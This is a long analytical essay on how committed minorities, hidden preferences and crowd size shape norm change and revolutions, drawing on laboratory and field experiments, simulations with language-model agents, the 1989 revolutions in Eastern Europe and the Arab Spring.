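The players had no fear and almost no preference to hide. They had little reason to care what a stranger's face was called, and a wrong answer lost them at most 10 cents. Shymanski and colleagues distinguish conventions, which can last simply because people benefit from doing the same thing, from norms, which the threat of punishment helps to keep in place. A regime's demand for public loyalty is much closer to a norm. Centola and his co-authors also point out that people's emotional attachment to an established behaviour could create resistance that was absent from their game.

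The committed minority also had an unusually easy task. When a quarter of a group uses the new name and everyone else uses the old one, a person using the new name loses an average of five cents a round, while a person using the old name gains five. Ordinary members who switched early would have borne that loss, but the confederates used the new name because the researchers had told them to. Real dissidents have to find people who will accept much larger losses for as long as the minority remains small.

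A government would also respond. If it jailed one in five members of a 25 percent minority, those still free would make up only 21 percent of the remaining population, the size of the largest minority that failed in the experiment. Nobody in the game could identify or remove the confederates. The players had equal influence, whereas a regime depends much more on some people's loyalty than on others'.

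The blue and green societies come closer to political life because members who moved early were penalized. But the penalty came from a fixed formula or from the members themselves. No ruler tracked how many people chose green and raised the penalty to keep that number down.

### Correcting beliefs about other people

Field experiments are less controlled than laboratory ones, but they study choices that matter to people outside the experiment. In *Misperceived Social Norms* (2020), Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott reported an experiment with 500 young married men in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia, where husbands typically had the final say over whether their wives worked. In private, 87 percent agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home, but about three-quarters of the men underestimated how many others in their session agreed.

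The researchers told a randomly chosen half of the men the true figure. All the men could then choose between a gift card and signing their wives up for a job-matching service. Of the men who had heard the figure, 32 percent chose the service, compared with 23 percent of the other men. A few months later, the wives of the men who had heard it were more likely to have applied and interviewed for a job outside the home. The difference in how many had such a job was too small to distinguish from chance.

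This is good evidence that correcting pluralistic ignorance can change behaviour, because the men received only a count of opinions, with no argument in favour of women working. It doesn't show that the same would happen under repression, since men who signed up their wives risked their neighbours' disapproval, but the state wanted more women to work. The experiment also did not follow a chain of people influencing one another, so it demonstrates only a possible first step in a cascade.

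In four surveys in Russia, Buckley and colleagues changed respondents' beliefs about Putin's popularity by randomly varying what they were told about it. People who received less flattering information became less likely to support him. The researchers also used list experiments to test whether respondents were only adjusting what they were willing to say, and concluded that the changes in support were genuine.

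Undercounting should affect both sets of respondents about equally, but list experiments give imprecise comparisons between groups. The evidence that the change was sincere is therefore weaker than the evidence that it happened. If Buckley and his co-authors are right, bad news about a ruler's popularity can both reduce private support and embolden opponents. But they measured only what people said in a survey, and withdrawing approval there is much easier than joining a protest.

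### When a larger crowd keeps people at home

An experiment on an actual protest produced the opposite response. In *Protests as Strategic Games*, Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2019) studied Hong Kong's annual 1 July march for democracy in 2016, which the authorities largely tolerated. A week before the march, the researchers asked students at one university whether they planned to take part and what percentage of the other students in the study they thought were planning to. The true figure was 17 percent. The day before the march, the researchers told a randomly chosen two-thirds of the students this figure, and two weeks after the march they asked all the students whether they had marched.

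Students who had guessed too low raised their estimate of the share of fellow students who would actually march by about 4.5 percentage points more than similar students who had not heard the figure. They then became less likely to march themselves. Students who had guessed too high lowered their estimate by about 9.5 points and became more likely to march. The table shows the results for the 1,234 students who completed the study, with the number of marchers calculated from the published percentages.

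| Student's first guess | Heard the true figure | Students | Marched | Percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 17 percent | No | 288 | 10 | 3.5 |
| Below 17 percent | Yes | 585 | 8 | 1.4 |
| Above 17 percent | No | 113 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Above 17 percent | Yes | 248 | 18 | 7.3 |

Only 37 students marched, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. If three of the 113 students had marched, rather than one, the difference among students who guessed too high would have fallen from 6.4 points to 4.6. Among those who guessed too low, the difference was only weakly significant. Part of the evidence for a real effect is that both sets of students moved in the direction opposite to their beliefs.

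Two common sources of error would also have pushed the results the other way. Students who wanted to please the researchers, or who took a larger march as a sign of a better cause, should have become more likely to join after hearing that more people planned to go. It also seems unlikely that students lied about marching, because their support for Hong Kong's independence, a much more radical position than marching, was no higher in list experiments than when they were asked directly.

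Cantoni and his co-authors offer three possible explanations. One is free riding, in which people leave a task to others because they will share the benefits anyway. Kuran's model rules this out. Consistent with free riding, students who scored higher on altruism and reciprocity were more likely to march, even among those with similar political views.

Another possibility is that students feared a larger march would provoke the police. They expected bigger protests to be more likely to succeed, but also more likely to meet a violent crackdown. The third explanation is that joining a small march is a stronger sign of commitment. Some marchers had learned beforehand that fewer people planned to go than they had thought, and their friends held more strongly anti-authoritarian views than other marchers' friends did. The researchers consider the evidence for all three explanations suggestive.

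In Granovetter's model, a larger crowd can only increase the number of people willing to join. But among these students, each additional percentage point of expected turnout reduced a student's own chance of marching by about half a point. To see how such a response would affect a series of marches, suppose turnout is 15 percent minus half of whatever people expect, and they always expect the last turnout to repeat. If a rumour leads them to expect 20 percent, only 5 percent come. The next march draws 12.5 percent, the one after that 8.75 percent, and turnout settles at 10 percent. A surprise in either direction fades, so there is no tipping point and no cascade.

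One march cannot show that all protests work this way. Cantoni and his co-authors acknowledge that the effect might disappear or reverse at a different level of turnout, even in the same march. They expect larger crowds to attract people in one-off uprisings that will either topple a ruler or fail, because there will be no later march to keep the movement alive. The same applies where all protest is illegal. If the police will attack a crowd of any size, a bigger crowd doesn't make an attack more likely, but it reduces each person's chance of being hurt. A threshold model may therefore suit a dictatorship better than a city that tolerates an annual march. Anyone who uses one still needs evidence that people there would join a larger crowd.

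Other studies have found that people are more likely to protest if others do. Cantoni and his co-authors cite González, who found this among peers in student protests in Chile. They also cite Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova, who found that the spread of an online social network increased protest turnout in Russia, and Manacorda and Tesei, who found the same for mobile phones in Africa. Cantoni and his co-authors object that these studies combine several influences. People can learn from a friend or by phone where a protest is and why it matters, as well as how many people are going.

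The objection is fair if the aim is to isolate the effect of expected turnout, but real protests combine all of these influences. Free riding could occur in Chile or Russia and still have less effect than everything else people learn from one another. It also matters less where people gain little by leaving an action to others. A Saudi husband, for example, could not get his wife a job by waiting for other husbands to sign up their wives.

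The Hong Kong study also shows that stated intentions can be a poor guide to behavior. Although 17 percent of students planned to march, only 3 percent did. The day before the march, students still expected a total turnout of more than 140,000, but only about 26,000 people came. One possible reason is that a bookseller who was due to lead the march withdrew that morning, fearing for his safety.

### Populations of language models

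Researchers have recently repeated the naming game with language models in place of people. Unlike citizens, these AI agents have no jobs to lose and cannot go to prison. Their choices depend on their training and on the wording of their instructions. Shymanski and colleagues cite assessments that found such agents inconsistent and biased when they stand in for people in social simulations.

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) found that populations of language models form shared conventions without central direction and that committed minorities can overturn them. The critical mass depended on which convention was in place and which one the minority was promoting. Some conventions changed with no committed agents, while others changed only when committed agents were a majority.

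In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) mapped these differences for every pair of conventions in several sets, including one of eight words for emotions. They used four openly available models that were small by current standards. In each round, two agents each chose a word, trying to match the other, and could see a short record of their own recent rounds. The researchers used equations to estimate the critical mass in very large populations and checked the estimates against simulations.

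In a population of DeepSeek agents, a committed minority of 3 percent could replace one of the words with another, but reversing the change took more than 63 percent. With a different pair, the agents abandoned one word without any committed minority, and no number of committed agents could bring it back. The agents' shared preferences for some words over others help to explain these differences. Quoting a single critical mass for a population would therefore be misleading, because a convention that resists one rival can give way easily to another.

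This makes indirect routes possible. Suppose it takes a minority of 50 percent to move a population from word A to word B, but 15 percent to move it from A to C and 20 percent to move it from C to B. A single group of 20 percent could then succeed by promoting C first and then B. If a separate group handled each step, the two would total 35 percent, which is still less than 50. Flint and colleagues found routes like this, including some to words that no minority could establish directly. However, fewer than 10 percent of routes through one intermediate word reduced the total size of the minorities needed, a smaller share than if the same thresholds had been assigned to pairs of words at random.

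A political version would be a campaign that first wins people over to a compromise and then moves them on from it. Flint and colleagues mention a human study in which an intermediate practice made an established norm easier to leave but risked becoming entrenched itself. Their own results cannot show whether citizens would respond this way, because the agents did not have to give up anything they valued.

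De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, had agents choose between opinions instead of names. They tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions, such as support for renewable energy or for fossil fuels. In each step, one agent learned what all the others currently supported and then chose a side. Agents had no memory of earlier steps and received no reward for agreeing.

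The researchers measured the balance of opinion, m, on a scale from −1, where everyone supports B, to 1, where everyone supports A. The chance that an agent chooses A is then

P(m) = ½ × {tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

Here β measures how strongly the agent follows the majority, h measures its own leaning towards A, and tanh is an S-shaped function. Suppose β is 2 and h is 0.1. The agent then chooses A about 60 percent of the time when the others are evenly split, but only 6 percent of the time when 90 percent of them support B. A population of such agents would move towards A if it started evenly split, but could stay with B for a long time if almost all of them started there.

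More than 60 percent of the opinion pairs tested on Google's Gemma 3 27B could trap a population in this way. In one test, De Marzo and his co-authors added 35 agents with a fixed opinion to 50 ordinary ones. The ordinary agents switched to that opinion and kept it after the 35 had gone. On an energy question, even 225 fixed agents produced only a temporary change.

There were 35 fixed agents to 50 others, so they made up 41 percent of the combined population, well above the critical mass in the human naming game. The abstract's phrase "small numbers of adversarial agents" understates their share. The stronger finding is that the change could outlast the agents that caused it, whereas the confederates in the human experiment stayed until the game ended.

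### The 3.5 percent rule

According to Flint and colleagues, published estimates of critical mass in human groups range from 0.3 percent, for some linguistic, political and social changes, to 40 percent, for women in leadership positions. These estimates cover very different kinds of minority and outcome, so their average would be meaningless.

The best-known threshold in politics is the "3.5 percent rule" of the political scientist Erica Chenoweth. It comes from a dataset of campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to remove a government or win independence for a territory. No campaign in the dataset failed if at least 3.5 percent of the population actively took part at its peak. In a country of ten million, that is 350,000 people.

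Chenoweth has since identified two uprisings that failed despite passing 3.5 percent, one in Brunei in 1962 and one that began in Bahrain in 2011. Many other campaigns succeeded with far fewer people. Chenoweth therefore treats the figure as a rule of thumb about past campaigns. So few campaigns have grown this large that their success rate is hard to estimate.

Centola and his co-authors chose the size of each minority in their experiments, so they could attribute the difference between success and failure to it. The 3.5 percent rule does not identify a critical mass in this sense, because it comes from historical campaigns whose size no researcher controlled. The campaigns that reached 3.5 percent probably already had wide support, and some faced governments too weak or too divided to stop them. These advantages could have produced both the large crowds and the victories.

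A crowd of 3.5 percent of the population can also have the support of many people who stayed at home. In the Hong Kong study, nearly six students had planned to march for every one who did. If an organiser paid 3.5 percent of a population to march, or used all their resources to reach that number for one afternoon, the crowd might have far less support behind it. The historical record is of little help in predicting what would happen next, because the people in it were not trying to reach 3.5 percent.

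Even a much larger crowd may win only part of what it wants. On 1 July 2003, about 500,000 people, roughly 7 percent of the population, marched in Hong Kong. The government withdrew the security law they were protesting, and the march eventually forced the city's leader to resign. But a committee widely seen as loyal to Beijing continued to choose his successors.

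## Eastern Europe in 1989

In early September 1989, about a thousand people gathered outside a church in Leipzig, in East Germany. By early November the crowds there numbered hundreds of thousands, the country's leader had lost power and the Berlin Wall was about to open. The crowds met in the same place on the same evening every week, so their growth is easier to follow than that of most uprisings.

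East Germany, also called the GDR, became a state in 1949 in the part of Germany that Soviet troops had occupied after the war. Its communist party, the SED, let other parties sit in parliament but not challenge its rule. About 500,000 people joined a revolt in June 1953 (Lohmann, *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?*, 1997), and Soviet troops crushed it. The government admitted to 25 deaths, but archives opened after German unification suggest there may have been hundreds. After that, discontented East Germans tended to leave. More than two and a half million had gone west by the early 1960s, according to Bleiker's *Nonviolent Struggle and the Revolution in East Germany* (1993). The government built the Berlin Wall in 1961 to keep the rest in, and the country had no more mass demonstrations until 1989.

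### From the May elections to the opening of the Wall

On 2 May 1989 Hungary's reforming communist government began to take down the barbed wire on its border with Austria. East Germans could holiday in Hungary, so a gap in the border fence gave them a way to reach the West without crossing the Berlin Wall. On 7 May East Germany held local elections, and police in Leipzig arrested more than 100 people who protested that officials had manipulated the vote.

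On 19 August, 661 East Germans crossed into Austria during a "Pan-European Picnic" at the border. Others took refuge in West German embassies and refused to go home. Erich Honecker, who had led the SED since 1971, declared that neither oxen nor donkeys could stop the progress of socialism. On 11 September Hungary opened the border to East Germans, and 15,000 of them reached the West within three days. Opposition groups were also forming in East Germany. The best known, New Forum, wanted a public dialogue with the government, but the Interior Ministry promptly declared it illegal.

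A small congregation had met every Monday since the early 1980s to pray for peace at St Nicholas Church in Leipzig. On 4 September, about 1,200 people gathered there with banners, according to Deutschlandmuseum's *The SED hates Mondays!*. Two weeks later, police arrested more than 100 people after the prayers. On 25 September, 6,000 people came, and Chronik der Wende's *The Fall of the Wall* dates the start of the Monday demonstrations to that evening.

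The next crowd, on 2 October, was three or four times as large. Bleiker writes that police dispersed it violently, whereas Museum in der Runden Ecke's *October 2, 1989* describes a peaceful march that the security forces tried to block. Two days later, police in Dresden used violence to stop 3,000 people from boarding trains carrying refugees from the embassy in Prague to West Germany. On 7 October the GDR celebrated its fortieth anniversary, with the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, among the guests. People demonstrated in nine cities that day, and police again used violence and made many arrests.

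Many people feared a massacre in Leipzig on Monday 9 October. The authorities assembled 8,000 police, soldiers and members of the Stasi, the secret police, and told hospitals to prepare beds. The historian Timothy Garton Ash, writing in The New York Review of Books in 2009, takes these details from Mary Elise Sarotte's history of 1989. About 70,000 people marched anyway, chanting "We are the people". They remained strictly nonviolent, and the assembled forces did not attack them. Chronik der Wende credits this partly to the marchers' presence of mind and partly to the restraint of the SED leadership.

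More than 120,000 people marched in Leipzig the following Monday. On 18 October the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, forced Honecker to resign and replaced him with Egon Krenz, his protégé. Krenz promised a turning point, but the protests spread. In Plauen, a city of 80,000 people, 35,000 demonstrated. On 4 November between 500,000 and a million people gathered in East Berlin, and state television broadcast it live. The government resigned on 7 November and the Politburo on 8 November.

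On the evening of 9 November, the Politburo's spokesman, Günter Schabowski, announced that East Germans could now travel abroad without special permission. At 10:30 a trusted West German newsreader told viewers that the gates in the Wall were wide open. They were still shut, but many East Berliners watched West German television and believed the report. It helped to open the gates by bringing more people to the crossings, where the guards let them through that night.

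### How large were the crowds?

Historians give different figures for several of the Leipzig demonstrations.

| Monday | Bleiker | Other counts |
|---|---|---|
| 4 September | | about 1,200 (Deutschlandmuseum) |
| 25 September | 6,000 | |
| 2 October | 25,000 | up to 20,000 (Museum in der Runden Ecke) |
| 9 October | 70,000 | about 70,000 (Chronik der Wende) |
| 16 October | over 120,000 | |
| 23 October | 300,000 | |
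| 30 October | 200,000 | |
| 6 November | 500,000 | over 300,000 (Lohmann) |
| 13 November | 300,000 | |
| 20 November | 250,000 | |

The gap for 6 November is the widest. Leipzig had a little over half a million residents, so Bleiker's figure would mean a crowd nearly as large as the city's population, which is hard to believe even if many people came from outside. His figures also fall by a third in the last week of October and then more than double, which may reflect how the crowds were counted more than how their size changed.

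These errors matter less for the early weeks. Even on the lowest figures in the table, the crowd more than tripled between 25 September and 2 October and more than tripled again by 9 October, before anyone knew whether the police would shoot.

### What East Germans thought beforehand

The best evidence of private opinion before the revolution comes from the Central Institute for Youth Research in Leipzig, a state body that regularly polled young people. According to Lohmann, respondents usually filled in written questionnaires in groups, so that nobody could trace an answer to a name. The institute chose people at random within large units such as state enterprises and school districts. Its samples usually exceeded 1,000 people but were not representative of the whole country by Western standards.

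Kuran's *Now out of Never* uses tables from these surveys, which show that young people's attachment to the state and faith in socialism fell sharply in the second half of the 1980s. This is unusually good evidence because the institute collected the answers before anybody knew that the government would fall. The surveys also complicate the idea that East Germans had always despised their government and merely hidden it, since some of the young people who marched in 1989 had apparently changed their minds only a few years before. But the surveys can't rule out that these young people had distrusted the institute's promise of anonymity and became less afraid of it as the decade went on.

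Very few East Europeans could learn from surveys what their neighbours thought. Kuran cites a Czechoslovak government bulletin on public opinion. Every issue carried a reminder to researchers that it was "not meant for the public, which means not even for your friends and acquaintances".

The speed of the collapse surprised almost everyone. In early 1990, Kuran arranged for the Allensbach Institute, a West German polling firm, to ask East Germans whether they had, a year earlier, expected a revolution. Most said it had surprised them. People usually exaggerate how well they foresaw an event, so the true share was probably higher.

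The opposition was no better prepared. The leaders of Leipzig's civic groups met on 24 September and agreed to meet again on 22 October, by which time Honecker had left office. Dale's *Of ‘Raisins’ and ‘Yeast’* also reports that Rainer Eppelmann, a leader of another opposition group, urged people in early October to stay away from demonstrations. One civic leader admitted to fearing the "force of the population".

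The Soviet Politburo did not discuss Germany on the day the Wall opened, because it was busy with preparations for secession in the Baltic republics. Ascherson (2009), in *1989*, recalls that he and other Western correspondents expected Poland and Hungary to become nearly free societies that still called themselves communist. The correspondents expected East Germany and Czechoslovakia to grow angry and isolated but not to change, and they were certain that Moscow would never let go of Germany.

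### Bargains in Poland and Hungary, crowds in Prague and Bucharest

Poland's communists lost power in 1989 without a cascade of street protests. Solidarity, the independent trade union, had 10 million members at its height in 1980–81, so Poles already knew roughly how many of them opposed the government. The government opened round-table talks with the opposition in February 1989 and held partly free elections on 4 June. Ascherson and other journalists realised that Polish communism had collapsed only when the results reached them in a Warsaw hotel. By August an adviser to Solidarity was forming a government.

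Hungary had even less popular mobilisation. Kotkin and Gross, in *Uncivil Society*, describe a round table that began as a negotiation within the regime and lasted three months, with 300 sessions and 500 participants. Some officials had come to favour a multiparty system, and others hoped to acquire property. These reformers helped strengthen a weak opposition, partly because they needed somebody to negotiate with.

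Czechoslovakia was more like East Germany. At the start of 1989 its security service counted no more than 500 active dissidents, with a core of about 60. Around 10,000 people gathered on Wenceslas Square in Prague on 28 October. On 17 November police beat students at a peaceful demonstration, and Radio Free Europe, an American-funded station, reported that the police had killed a student named Martin Šmíd. Šmíd was alive, and learned of his reported death from his father when he came home the next evening. The false report helped swell the crowds, which reached 200,000 within days. On 27 November about a million people joined a general strike.

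Romania's government fell even though it faced hardly any organised opposition and killed people to stay in power. The dictator, Nicolae Ceaușescu, fled Bucharest by helicopter on 22 December. The official death toll is 1,104, and most of the victims died after he fled.

Kotkin and Gross note that Poland had by far the strongest opposition organisation, yet the huge street protests took place in East Germany and Romania, where opponents were few and scattered. A threshold model can explain this pattern. A crowd can change everyone's expectations at once when nobody knows how many others agree with them. It reveals relatively little if people already know, and opponents can then use that knowledge to bargain. But four countries are a small sample, and Hungary fits the pattern badly because it had neither a strong opposition nor large crowds.

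### Beijing

China's communist government stopped a mass movement by force that same year. Students began gathering in Tiananmen Square in Beijing in April 1989, and by mid-May the crowds in the city had reached about a million. The government declared martial law on 20 May, and residents blocked the first troops who tried to enter. On the night of 3 June the army returned and fired on people as it advanced to the square. Estimates of the dead range from hundreds to several thousand.

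The crowds in Beijing were many times the size of the one in Leipzig on 9 October, so size alone can't explain why the Leipzig movement survived. No one can tell from the quiet that followed in China how many people still privately supported the students. In Kuran's model, a harsh enough penalty can return a population to silence without changing anyone's private preferences.

The shooting in Beijing also influenced events in Europe. It took place on the day of the Polish election, and Garton Ash remembers watching footage of the dead and wounded in the office of a Polish opposition newspaper. He argues that it showed both opposition leaders and reforming communists what a violent confrontation could lead to, and that they tried harder to avoid one. In Leipzig, the memory of the shooting could have kept some people at home and given those who did march a reason to stay peaceful.

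### Hidden preferences and informative crowds

Kuran's explanation best fits the general course of the revolution. The protests followed a long silence, grew rapidly once a few thousand people had come forward, and surprised even those taking part, as we would expect if most East Germans hid their opposition and each waited for others to act.

The model explains the events of early October less well. Police violence on 2, 4 and 7 October should have made protest less attractive, yet the next Leipzig crowd was about three times as large as the previous one. The model allows for this if expected support rose enough to more than offset the danger. But nobody measured expected support that week, so the model would have fit a smaller crowd equally well. It also doesn't explain why the 8,000 men held back on 9 October.

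The later demands are even harder to interpret. In October the Leipzig crowds chanted "We are the people". In late November they began to chant "We are one people", a call to unite with West Germany, and in March 1990 the Christian Democrats, who favoured rapid unification, won 40.9 percent of the vote in East Germany's first free election. People may have wanted unification all along and now dared to admit it, or they may have come to want it only after visiting the West. The events fit both explanations, but explaining them only as the revelation of hidden preferences would require assuming the first.

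Lohmann's theory, in which people infer from turnout how many moderates are discontented, better explains the dangerous weeks. The danger on 9 October may have kept some people at home, but the seventy thousand who came despite thinking they might be shot were stronger evidence of discontent than the same number would have been on a safe evening.

Lohmann's theory also explains why the demonstrations later faded. There were 42 Monday demonstrations between 1989 and 1991, in five cycles, and she argues that they faded slowly because they revealed less and less new information. A simpler explanation for part of the decline is that the protesters were getting what they wanted. Turnout in Leipzig fell after the Wall opened, and by the following spring the government had gone and the country had held a free election.

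It is also unclear what people learned from the crowds. Lohmann argues that the crowds revealed hidden information about how malign the regime was. But East Germans had lived under it for forty years, and many watched West German television every night, so they must have known most of this already. They knew far less about how many of their neighbours would publicly oppose the regime. If that was the main thing they learned, the crowds did more to help people coordinate than to change their opinion of the government.

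### Friends, organisers and a familiar meeting place

In *Origins of a Spontaneous Revolution*, Opp, Voss and Gern use a representative survey of 1,300 Leipzig residents, carried out in November and December 1990, to determine who brought people to the demonstrations. They also interviewed 209 members of opposition groups.

Political discontent drew people to the Leipzig demonstrations more than economic discontent did, and it mattered most among people who thought their own participation would make a difference. According to Opp and Gern (1993), in *Dissident Groups, Personal Networks, and Spontaneous Cooperation*, the incentives to take part came mainly through networks of friends, and opposition groups had little effect. Nobody had to announce a date or a route, because everyone in Leipzig knew that people gathered outside St Nicholas Church after Monday prayers. A small group of friends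 could decide to go and be confident of finding others there.

Opp and Gern also found that the repression people expected had no bearing on whether they took part. This is a problem for every theory in which a larger crowd attracts people by making protest safer. But memory is more likely to have distorted this finding than their others, because the interviewers asked about fear a year after a revolution in which the police had not fired. Someone who had been terrified on 9 October might well remember being brave.

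Lohmann makes a similar complaint about the question of influence. People who knew the protests had succeeded would naturally say they had expected to make a difference. "The potential for hindsight bias is mind-boggling," she writes. She also doubts that people need an inflated idea of their own influence to protest, and uses a game to show why.

In one model, ten people each decide whether to join a revolt that succeeds if at least three take part. Success is worth one point to everyone. Joining has a personal cost that varies at random between zero and one point, and each person joins only if that cost is smaller than their chance of tipping the outcome. The game has three equilibria, in which each person's chance of joining is zero, 3.6 percent or 28.2 percent. If everyone overestimates their influence by a tenth, the figures become zero, 3.2 and 29.7 percent. People can therefore have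 good reason to protest without overestimating their influence, and overestimating it hardly changes the result. But Lohmann concedes that this approach has difficulty explaining crowds of hundreds of thousands, because nobody in a crowd that large has much chance of tipping the outcome.

Dale accepts that the civic groups did little to bring people onto the streets in early October. The political scientist Laurence McFalls surveyed about 200 people and found that 45 percent had demonstrated at least once but only 5.5 percent belonged to a civic organisation. In the northern city of Schwerin, workers at a machine factory told the small New Forum group that a demonstration would take place on Monday whatever the group decided.

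However, he objects to calling the revolution spontaneous, because organisers had established the familiar meeting place. During the 1980s, radical pastors and opposition activists had turned the peace prayers at St Nicholas into an occasion for criticising the government, and activists resisted when the church tried to cancel the prayers in 1988. In early 1989, people who had applied to emigrate turned the prayers into protests. Outside Leipzig, political groups organised the great majority of protests, at least until October.

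New Forum may also have encouraged people who never joined it. Its founders printed their home addresses on its leaflets, and on one day 190 people called at the Berlin flat of Bärbel Bohley, one of its leaders. About 3,000 people signed its founding appeal straight away, and more than 200,000 eventually did. Each signature was a public preference that the next visitor could see, so the illegal petition could encourage others much as a crowd does. But the group's reach was limited. Dale's *Who were 'the people'?* cites a survey of New Forum's Berlin members in which almost three-quarters had higher education and only an eighth called themselves workers.

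Personal networks explain how people reached the square, but they don't explain the timing well, because East Germans already had these networks in 1988 and St Nicholas already held Monday prayers. The most visible candidate for what changed in 1989 is emigration. A family that left through Hungary revealed its opinion of the GDR to everyone who had known them, and didn't need a crowd to feel safe. In the first half of the year, 46,000 people left legally, more than in all of 1988. By November about 10,000 a day were leaving, and hospitals, factories and public transport were short of staff.

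### The party and Moscow

Kotkin and Gross think that the communist establishment brought down its own system in 1989, and that most writers have focused on the wrong people. They call this establishment "uncivil society" and put it at 5 to 7 percent of the population, including families. In their account, it had borrowed more from the West than it could repay, had lost the ability to correct its mistakes, and did not know what to do once Gorbachev changed the rules. People then rushed to abandon the regimes because others were doing so, like depositors in a bank run.

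This explains Hungary better than the theories about crowds do, since officials there began dismantling their own system before many people had demanded it. It also helps explain why Krenz and his colleagues kept making concessions in late October and November.

Debt did not cause the East German authorities' restraint in Leipzig on 9 October 1989. Police were still beating demonstrators on 7 October, and the authorities had 8,000 men ready in Leipzig on the 9th, so the leadership had not obviously lost its nerve by then. Debt can't have been most leaders' main concern either, because Honecker had hidden the scale of it from his colleagues, and Krenz received an honest report only at the end of October. By that time the Leipzig crowds had already reached at least 100,000. Debt may have deepened the panic after that.

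Another weakness is that the argument fits almost any outcome. Kotkin and Gross write that some establishments fell because they gave in, and others because they refused and so exposed themselves to a run. Garton Ash objects that states can live with large debts for a very long time, and that the bank-run analogy leaves out what the crowds demanded. He also rejects the claim that dissidents did not inspire or lead the events in Prague, where 300,000 people called for the dissident playwright Václav Havel to become president. The two sides may be describing different weeks. Civic Forum, the Czechoslovak opposition's umbrella group, did not exist when the police beat the students on 17 November, so it can't have started the protests, but somebody had to call the nationwide general strike ten days later.

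Gorbachev's decision not to rescue allied governments is the only one of these explanations that applies to the whole region. Soviet troops had crushed revolts in East Germany in 1953 and Hungary in 1956, and a Soviet-led invasion in 1968 had stopped reforms that Czechoslovakia's own communist party had begun. In August 1989 Poland's communist leader, Mieczysław Rakowski, spoke to Gorbachev by telephone and wrote in his diary that Gorbachev had ruled out a return to martial law. Garton Ash believes East Germany could have lasted many more years, poor and in debt, if Moscow had decided differently.

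Soviet withdrawal made the revolutions possible but doesn't explain the form they took. Gorbachev had led the Soviet Union since 1985, but the East German crowds appeared only in the autumn of 1989. He also left Honecker with his own police, army and Stasi, who could have shot people in Leipzig without Soviet help. Romania's government did shoot protesters, although no Soviet troops had been stationed there since 1958. China's leaders had no foreign protector to lose and kept power by force.

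Gorbachev's policy seems to have worked partly by changing what East Germans expected. Once they thought that Soviet tanks would stay in their barracks, a crowd of any given size looked safer to join and more likely to win. In Kuran's terms, this would have lowered the tipping point for the whole country, even if nobody changed their opinion of the SED.

Several people who did much to bring down the GDR did not intend to. Honecker staged an anniversary celebration that drew demonstrators in nine cities, and a newsreader reported a border opening that had not yet happened. Gorbachev thought the changes would stop at the Soviet frontier, but the Soviet Union broke up two years later. He later told the historian Robert Conquest that he would "probably not" have done the same again if he had known where it would lead.

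## The Arab Spring and later uprisings

On 17 December 2010 Mohamed Bouazizi, a street vendor in the Tunisian town of Sidi Bouzid, set himself on fire after police seized his vegetable stand. Eight weeks later, protesters had driven the presidents of Tunisia and Egypt from office, and uprisings were starting in several other Arab countries. Researchers know more about how these crowds formed than about those in Leipzig in 1989, because many participants left records online and some answered surveys within weeks. The outcomes also varied much more than in Eastern Europe, so the Arab uprisings are a better guide to where cascades stop.

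### Tunisia and Egypt

Protests broke out in Sidi Bouzid within hours and spread through other poor inland towns. In the second week of January police shot and killed demonstrators in Thala and Kasserine, but the crowds kept growing and reached Tunis, the capital. On 13 January President Zine El Abidine Ben Ali, who had ruled for 23 years, promised on television not to run again. The next day tens of thousands of people filled the centre of Tunis, and by evening Ben Ali had fled the country for Saudi Arabia.

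By then, Egyptian activists had chosen 25 January, a public holiday called Police Day, for their own protest. Wael Ghonim, a marketing manager at Google, helped run a Facebook page in memory of Khaled Said, a young man from Alexandria whom two policemen had killed in June 2010. The page had hundreds of thousands of followers. At the end of December, Ghonim contacted Ahmed Maher, a leader of the activist group 6 April Youth, and the two agreed to plan the protest together. Ben Ali fled about two weeks later, so his fall can't explain why they planned the protest, though it may help explain how many people came.

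Protests in Egypt had rarely drawn more than 1,000 people, but estimates for 25 January exceed 30,000. The organisers had published four starting points in Cairo and others in six other cities, all for two o'clock. At noon, some of their closest supporters set out on an unannounced march through poorer parts of Cairo to gather a crowd before the main protests began. The published plan didn't mention Tahrir Square, in central Cairo, but by late afternoon marchers from at least four places had reached it.

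Three days later, on Friday 28 January, even larger crowds overwhelmed the police, and the government sent the army onto the streets. Bigger protests followed on 1 and 4 February, and again on 11 February, when well over a million people were out across the country and President Hosni Mubarak resigned after almost 30 years in power.

Hardly anyone had expected the Egyptian uprising. On 25 January 2011 the American secretary of state, Hillary Clinton, said her government considered Egypt's government stable. Many academic specialists had spent the previous decade explaining why Arab governments lasted so long. One of them, the political scientist Gregory Gause, published an article later that year called "Why Middle East Studies Missed the Arab Spring". The Egyptian authorities assumed that only the Muslim Brotherhood, the largest opposition movement, could have produced such a crowd, so they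 jailed some of its leaders, although it had not backed the first protest. The turnout surprised even the organisers. One of them reached his starting point before two o'clock and found between 2,000 and 4,000 people there, most of them strangers to him.

Kuran's theory predicts this kind of surprise, but surprise alone doesn't show that Egyptians had been hiding their views. Strikes and small protests had been common for years, so some of the discontent was already public. Specialists may have known about it and misjudged what it could lead to.

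### Where the example stopped working

Egyptians learned from Ben Ali's flight that a crowd could remove an Arab president with a large police force in under a month. That would have led each of them to expect a larger turnout and a better chance of winning. They can have learned little about Mubarak from it, so their opinions of the government would not have changed.

News of uprisings abroad doesn't persuade everyone who hears it to protest. Syrians across the country could follow events in Tunis and Cairo on television, yet their uprising began in March 2011 in relatively peripheral areas rather than the capital. In *Social Movement Theory and the Onset of the Popular Uprising in Syria*, Leenders argues that social networks were key because they led people to see events abroad as an opportunity at home. This fits the idea of a complex contagion, in which people take a risk only after several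 others they know encourage them.

Four rulers lost power in this wave. Ben Ali and Mubarak fell first. Muammar Gaddafi of Libya fell after a civil war and months of NATO bombing, and Ali Abdullah Saleh of Yemen left under a negotiated deal. Bahrain's monarchy crushed an uprising in March 2011 with the help of Saudi troops. In Syria, Bashar al-Assad fought a civil war and held on to power until December 2024. The kings of Morocco and Jordan offered constitutional changes, and Saudi Arabia announced an enormous programme of public spending. None of these three countries faced an uprising on the scale of Egypt's.

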